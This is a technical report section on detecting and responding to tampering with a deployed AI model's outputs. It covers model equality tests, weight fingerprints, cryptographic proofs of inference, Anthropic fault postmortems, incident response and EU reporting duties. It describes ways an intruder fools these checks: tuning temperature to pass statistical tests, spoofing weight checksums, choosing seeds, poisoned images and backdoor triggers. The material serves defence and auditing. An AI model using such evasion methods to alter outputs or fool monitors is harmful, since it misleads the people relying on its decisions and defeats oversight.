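Customers without the weights or seeds can test whether two services produce the same range of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a reference model and a suspect service several times. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, then calculate a distance:

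distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples should be as similar as answers from the same sample, so the distance should be near zero. The test raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught every case in which one model was replaced with an unrelated one. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11, with a 1% limit on false alarms. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag does not imply an attack, because a provider may have compressed the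 model or set it up differently.

Newer tests are more sensitive. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues used a few hundred requests to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time, with no false alarms on 26 ordinary honest services. *KBF* (2026) detected all 155 substitutions it tested and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine services. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that harmless changes, such as a new system prompt or different sampling settings, can still look like a new model in such tests.

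These results do not help detect 500 altered decisions in 1,000,000 responses. A sample of 250 responses has only a 12% chance of including at least one altered decision, and a single odd answer would barely change the distance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, cautions that passing the test does not guarantee faithful service.

An intruder can also adjust a model's outputs to match the statistics a test checks. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its text was, on average, as predictable to the reference model as genuine text. A test based on that average then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

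### Checksums of weights in memory

A checker can periodically fingerprint the weights in GPU memory and compare the result with a stored value. This can expose a weight backdoor before anyone uses its trigger, which none of the output checks can do. For most models, each check reads about as much memory as generating one token. The stored value should come from a clean replica rather than from the model file, because inference servers often rearrange or compress weights while loading them.

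If code in the serving process calculates the fingerprint, the result is another self-report. A random challenge, as in attestation, would stop an intruder from reusing an old result, but an intruder who saved the original values of the changed weights can still compute the right answer. The check is therefore more reliable against memory faults, where an attacker has changed the weights but does not control the code that reads them.

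A chip could do this checking itself. *SANAI* (2026) describes a checking circuit for models with 8-bit weights. The circuit takes weights in groups of 16 and protects the top seven bits of each. It stores each group's 14 check bits in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights, so it needs no extra memory. It detected all single-bit flips and would add 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its power use. These results come from a chip-design tool and a small image classifier. The agency can't add such a circuit to GPUs it already owns.

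### Cryptographic proofs of inference

To recompute an answer, a verifier needs the model's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A cryptographic proof of inference lets a verifier who doesn't have the weights check that a particular model produced an answer. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, a program writes the model's calculation as equations between integers and produces a proof that every equation holds. The verifier checks the proof with random tests, without running the model.

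*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains sumcheck, one of the main techniques. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, and sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of challenge and reply. A claim about a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false claim will almost certainly fail one of them. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value in the model, using exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

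The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM needed more than 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November, and cites the risk of an attacker tampering with a model's output as one reason to want such proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduced another system the same month and compares it with FlashProve.

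| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Proof size | Tokens where the provable version's first choice differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens per second | Under 200 kB | Not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 tokens per second | 134.8 MiB | 13.7% |

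The speeds come from different GPUs and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Proving still takes far longer than answering. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times the calculation it proves, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's at 70 to 95 times.

At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving all the agency's decisions would cost up to $64,000 a day, or $640 for a random 1%. FlashProve normally proves one token after a text of 1,024 tokens, which would suit a short application with a one-word decision. At its reported speed, proving a 1% sample would take about 26 hours of GPU time a day, so two GPUs would be enough. Proving every decision would take 107 GPUs, compared with 20 replicas to make the decisions.

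Another drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that the proof covers an integer version of the model. An operator has to serve that version or accept that some legitimate answers will have no valid proof. The loss of quality from using the integer version can be small. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

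*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer version by proving random pieces of the original floating-point calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random pieces include at least one wrong piece with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k, the same formula as for sampled decisions. By default, the guarantee applies only when at least half the work or half the tokens are wrong, and Song excludes small changes made to the output after an honest calculation. If an intruder changed one token in a 20-token decision letter, only 5% of the tokens would be wrong, which is below the default threshold.

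A verifier who accepts weaker guarantees can get evidence faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a few of them on request. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. The faster method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different internal values.

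The agency has its own copy of the weights, so it can recompute outputs and get almost the same assurance as a proof would give, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Proofs would be more valuable to an applicant, a court or an outside auditor who cannot see the model. A proof also does not show that the committed weights are good, so a model with a backdoor would pass.

### Faults at Anthropic that nobody was hiding

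Some of the best public evidence on how long a changed output can go unnoticed comes from accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that made some Claude models' answers worse. In April 2026, the company published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its programming assistant.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Extent |
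|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, with the rollout continuing past 16 September | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens appear | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Three models |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most likely token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | One model for certain, probably others |
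| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to write less made coding worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A 3% fall in one evaluation |

Users began to complain in early August 2025, but their reports looked like ordinary variation, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still scores well. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different hardware. For privacy reasons, engineers had limited access to users' conversations, which made the bad answers harder to find. The compiler error could affect a prompt on one run and not the next, and turning on debugging tools changed its behaviour.

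The first fault lasted a month before Anthropic began to deploy a fix. Even at its smallest, it affected 16 times the share of requests that the agency's intruder changes, and nobody was trying to hide it. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the live service. Comparing a sample of live answers with a reference copy would probably have exposed the two token faults sooner, because the correct model assigns a very low score to a character from the wrong language.

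Recomputation would have been less useful for the 2026 faults, because the model correctly processed the shortened histories and poor instruction that Claude Code sent it. A reference copy given the same input would have produced equally bad answers. The fault that deleted parts of the history had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The instruction had also passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found the 3% fall only when it ran a wider set of evaluations. Both investigations began after reports from users.

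### Checks for a classifier and for a chatbot

The agency's model works as a classifier because it chooses between two answers. That makes recomputation simple, and it should be the agency's main check:

1. Set every replica to choose the highest-scoring token, and use a repeatable mode if the loss of speed is acceptable.
2. Recompute 10,000 decisions a day from the gateway's records, for example 7,000 approvals and 3,000 refusals. This would expose 500 false approvals within a day almost certainly, and 500 false refusals with a probability of 88%.
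3. Treat any disagreement with a large score gap as a possible incident, and watch for small ones that mostly come from one replica or go in one direction.
4. Send canaries to each new replica before it receives real applications, and to all replicas every hour, to catch crude faults quickly.

Checksums of the weights are worth adding if the GPUs are shared or use a type of memory in which researchers have flipped bits. Statistical comparison would add little, because the agency can check individual decisions.

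A chatbot gives long, varied answers, so a canary rarely has one correct reply. An operator with the weights should use Token-DiFR on a random sample and check both the average gap for each replica and the largest gaps in each conversation. The gateway should choose and record the seed for each request. If the replica chose its own seed, an intruder could try many until the genuine model happened to give the desired answer, and the output would still pass the check. The gateway must also record the full prompt, including earlier messages and retrieved documents. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts the tokens, so an operator who uses it would need to adapt the check.

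If the operator can't share seeds with the reference copy, it can measure how predictable the text is, but may need five to ten times as many samples. An operator that rents a closed model can't recompute answers itself, but it can run statistical tests to detect a wholesale substitution and ask the provider for attestation or proofs of sampled answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests another arrangement, in which the customer recomputes parts of the calculation inside protected hardware and allows for small rounding differences.

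Chatbot users can often tell when an answer is bad. The operator should give them a simple way to report a reply, and should attach the request's identifier to each report so that staff can recompute that exact reply.

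## Responding when tampering is suspected

Suppose a day's recomputation finds five approvals that the trusted reference copy clearly rejects, all from the same replica. Restarting that replica at once would be a mistake, because it would erase the replica's memory, which may hold the only evidence of how the answers changed.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, advise organisations to weigh a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation. Their guide is the third revision of SP 800-61, from the US standards agency NIST. It no longer gives detailed instructions, because these change often and vary between technologies. The agency could apply its general advice in this order:

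1. Secure the records held outside the replica.
2. Take the replica out of traffic and copy its memory.
3. Decide whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a hardware fault.
4. Find the last moment at which the replica's records are reliable.
5. Replace credentials.
6. Rebuild from signed artifacts and attest again.
7. Recompute the affected decisions, remove suspect training data and decide whether to roll back later models.

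### Securing records before touching the replica

An intruder who notices that the replica has lost its traffic may use stolen credentials to delete evidence elsewhere. The agency should therefore first copy the gateway's records, the anchors, the network sensor's data, the registry's history and the cloud provider's records to a storage account that no existing credential can change. It should also suspend any scheduled deletion.

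Automation can also destroy evidence. The orchestrator restarts containers that fail a health check, and an agency that replaces its replicas every day would erase the suspect one within a day. Staff should pause restarts and scheduled replacement for the suspect replica, and stop the retraining job.

Staff should also stop the AIOps agent from making repairs during the investigation. False records from a compromised replica can mislead the agent, and even a sensible repair, such as replacing the replica, would erase any evidence in the replica's memory. The agent can still help search records if it has read-only access and staff check what it finds.

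Investigators also need a record of their own actions. One option Nelson and colleagues mention is a paper logbook, which an intruder cannot edit.

### Isolating the replica without losing its memory

The gateway should stop sending applications to the replica, but the serving process should keep running. The other 19 replicas would each handle about 52,600 applications a day instead of 50,000. The agency should then use a device outside the host to block the replica's other network traffic, because an intruder who controls the host could remove a blocking rule configured on it.

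Nelson and colleagues suggest that security software could automatically halt an infected container. That makes sense for fast-spreading malware, but when tampering is suspected, the software should pause the container without ending its processes.

If the replica runs in a virtual machine, the hypervisor can copy its memory without relying on the replica's own operating system. Kubernetes can also save a running container's state to a file, but the host creates that file, so an intruder who controls the host could falsify it. Either method may leave out the GPU's memory, which holds the weights, so staff should keep the serving process running until they have copied that too. The hypervisor can't read the memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the agency would need a collection tool inside it, and an intruder there could feed that tool false data.

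The copies will contain applicants' details and working passwords, so the agency should encrypt them and limit who can open them.

Some organisations let an intruder continue for a while to watch what they do. If the agency did this, it would issue about 21 more false approvals every hour, at the current rate of 500 a day. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder could also reach other systems during the delay, and advise consulting the legal department first. The agency already has the replica's memory and the gateway's records, so it would probably gain little by waiting.

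### Attack, software fault or hardware fault

The agency can compare several observations.

| Observation | Attack | Software fault | Hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas affected | One, or all that share an altered image | All that share a version or setting | Those on one GPU or machine |
| Start of the errors | May follow an unexplained login, upload or package | Usually follows a release or a changed setting | May follow a rise in memory errors |
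| Direction of the errors | Often one way, or tied to a phrase or group | Often tied to a type of input | Usually unrelated to who benefits |
| Gateway's record and replica's log | May contradict each other | Usually agree | Usually agree |
| Same applications on a new replica elsewhere | Correct, unless the image is altered | Usually wrong again | Correct |
| Same applications on a new replica on the same machine | Correct, unless the intruder controls the host | Usually wrong again | May be wrong again |

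A contradiction between the gateway and the replica's log is the strongest sign of an attack. A fault in the model's calculation doesn't normally cause one, because the server logs the same wrong answer it returns. A bug that swapped two applicants' replies could, but each swap between a refusal and an approval would produce one false refusal and one false approval. In the agency's case, hundreds of refusals a day reached applicants as approvals and no approvals arrived as refusals, which points to an attack.

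Some attacks resemble faults. A poisoned container image gives the same wrong answers on every new replica, as a bug would, so staff should compare the image with the source code and an earlier build. A Rowhammer attack looks like failing memory, so they should find out which other programs used the GPU.

An error that staff cannot reproduce is not proof of an intruder, because ordinary faults can also be intermittent, as Anthropic's compiler error was. The agency should still treat the incident as an attack until it finds another cause, because isolating one replica causes little disruption and lost evidence cannot be recovered.

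### Finding when the records stopped being reliable

The agency needs to know when the intruder got in, to identify which records and credentials are suspect, and when the first decision changed, to work out how many applicants are affected. These dates may be weeks apart.

To find the first altered decision, staff can recompute 200 of the replica's approvals from each of the past 90 days, using the gateway's records. On a day with 500 false approvals among 15,500, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

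1 − (1 − 500/15,500)^200 ≈ 99.9%

The 18,000 recomputations would take one reference machine less than nine hours. Staff should sample every day, because an intruder may have stopped for a while and started again.

If the samples contain false approvals from the last six days but none from earlier, that is good evidence that tampering on the present scale began six days ago. It doesn't rule out a small trial beforehand. If the intruder first changed only five decisions a day, a daily sample of 200 would miss all five on 94% of days.

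Evidence of entry should come from outside the replica. It might be an unexpected connection, an upload to the registry or a new permission in the cloud account. If the intruder used a poisoned package, its publication time gives the earliest possible date of entry, and the agency's build records show which image first contained it.

Another common mistake is to date the break-in from the replica's own logs, because an intruder can write false entries that make the break-in look more recent. The last reliable moment is the last anchor before the earliest sign of entry. Later records may provide clues, but the agency should accept them only where an independent source agrees. If it finds no sign of entry, it should go back to the last time someone independently confirmed that the replica was clean.

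Investigators can also use the duration of the tampering to infer where the intruder is hiding. If the agency replaces its replicas every day, a change confined to one replica's memory could not have lasted six days. The other 19 replicas start from the same image and give correct answers, so the image is an unlikely cause. More likely, the intruder controls the host, has changed that replica's settings, or keeps returning through an unpatched flaw.

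### Replacing credentials and rebuilding

Intruders may steal credentials and leave themselves a way back in, as in the LiteLLM gateway attack that Gund and Maniath describe in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026). When the agency isolates the replica, it should also revoke any credential that could change logs, images or deployments. Once it knows when the intruders got in, it can replace every other password, key and token that the replica or its host has held since then.

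Issuing a new key is not enough if the old one still works, as LiteLLM's unrevoked key did in October. The agency should create the new credentials on a computer it trusts and give them only to rebuilt replicas, since an intruder could copy them from a compromised replica.

Staff should rebuild the replica from a signed image and model. They should also confirm that the signed files date from before the break-in, or make a new build from reviewed source code. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups and other restoration files for signs of compromise, and removing the root cause before putting a restored system back into use. An old image may contain the flaw that let the intruder in. If it does, the agency must patch the image before using it.

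If the host is suspect, the agency should reinstall it or move the replica to another machine. Nelson and colleagues say the hardware may even need to be replaced when a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known. A hardware fault requires a different GPU but doesn't by itself require new passwords.

The new replica should pass attestation and a set of canary requests before it receives real applications. For the first week, the agency could recompute 5% of its decisions, or 2,500 a day. If the same tampering continued, about 25 of those 2,500 would be wrong.

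Staff must also examine the other 19 replicas, the gateway and the build system. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an intruder active on other machines indefinitely.

### Rechecking the decisions

The replica returned 300,000 responses in six days. About 93,000 were approvals, and about 3,000 of those were false. One reference machine can recompute 50,000 decisions a day, so it could recheck the approvals in just under two days. It should use the gateway's copy of each application and the model version that was in service on the date of the decision. If rounding reverses one decision in 10,000, the agency should expect about nine disagreements in addition to the false approvals.

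The agency has many more applications to recheck if it doesn't know when the tampering started or which replica was affected. The table is based on a gateway that has kept 30 days of applications, all of which need rechecking if the start date is unknown.

| What the agency knows | Responses | Approvals to recheck | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica and start date | 300,000 | 93,000 | 1.9 days |
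| Replica only | 1,500,000 | Up to 465,000 | 9.3 days |
| Start date only | 6,000,000 | 1,803,000 | 36 days |
| Neither | 30,000,000 | Up to 9,015,000 | 180 days |

Sampling can avoid most of this work. If the only unknown is which replica was compromised, the agency can recompute 1% of the service's approvals from the six days. That takes about nine hours and should find about 30 false approvals, all from the same replica. Staff can then recheck all of that replica's decisions.

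The agency should also recompute the replica's 207,000 refusals, which would take about four more days. The known tampering favoured applicants, but the intruder may also have caused some wrongful refusals, and those applicants may urgently need the money.

A caseworker should review each changed decision before the agency acts on it. The reference copy shows what the approved model would have decided, which may itself be wrong. Some recipients may have had no part in the attack and may already have spent the money. The agency can hold unsent payments during the reviews.

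### Training data and later models

The agency should quarantine all 300,000 of the replica's cases, not just the 3,000 false approvals, because the intruder may have altered the recorded applications too. This removes only 1% of the month's 30 million training cases, while the false approvals alone would make up 0.01%. If the intruder gained access before the first known false approval, the quarantine should start from the date of access.

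Any model trained on these cases is suspect, and so is any later model trained from it or on its decisions. To trace these models, the agency needs a list of the data and starting model used for each version. Without that list, it should assume that every version trained after the break-in is affected.

If the false approvals share a phrase, staff can add that phrase to 1,000 applications that the new model refuses and count how many it then approves. A large number would confirm a backdoor. If the number is small, staff can rule out only that phrase, since the intruder may have used others.

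The agency should return to the last model trained before the break-in and retrain from there without the quarantined cases, because it would be hard to prove that a suspect model is safe, and a month-old model is usually only slightly out of date. An exception might be a new model that fixes a serious error in the old one. The agency could keep using the new model temporarily and have caseworkers review its approvals.

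A contaminated model also creates more decisions to recheck, because all 20 replicas use it. In ten days it would process 10 million applications and approve about 3 million. Recomputing the approvals with the previous model would take one machine about 60 days, and some results would differ for legitimate reasons. If staff know the trigger phrase, they should search for it first.

False telemetry may also have influenced other systems. The agency should recalculate the baselines of its drift monitors and review every change the AIOps agent has made since the break-in, particularly new packages and weaker security settings.

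### Logging and reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short if an intruder stays hidden for longer. Automatic logging also doesn't make the records independent of the system that produces them.

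These logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this type of system. Systems already in service by then have more time unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The agency probably has no duty yet to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, though it should ask a lawyer. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone Article 73. But that article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed.

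When the duty applies, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, which would help if the agency were still rechecking millions of decisions. False approvals alone might not count as a serious incident, but false refusals are more likely to, because the definition includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

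Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Restarting the replica to see whether the errors stop could break this rule if the provider does it before informing them.

If the agency bought the system from the company that developed the underlying model, that company would normally report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The National Law Review notes that the separate duties for general-purpose models were not delayed, so the model's developer may already have its own obligations.

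The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, may impose a more urgent deadline. If the intruder could read applications, the agency may have to notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours.

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an AI cybersecurity playbook on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It is therefore more useful for warning other operators than for examining a replica. The affected agency could share the malicious package's fingerprint or the addresses the intruder used, after removing applicants' details.
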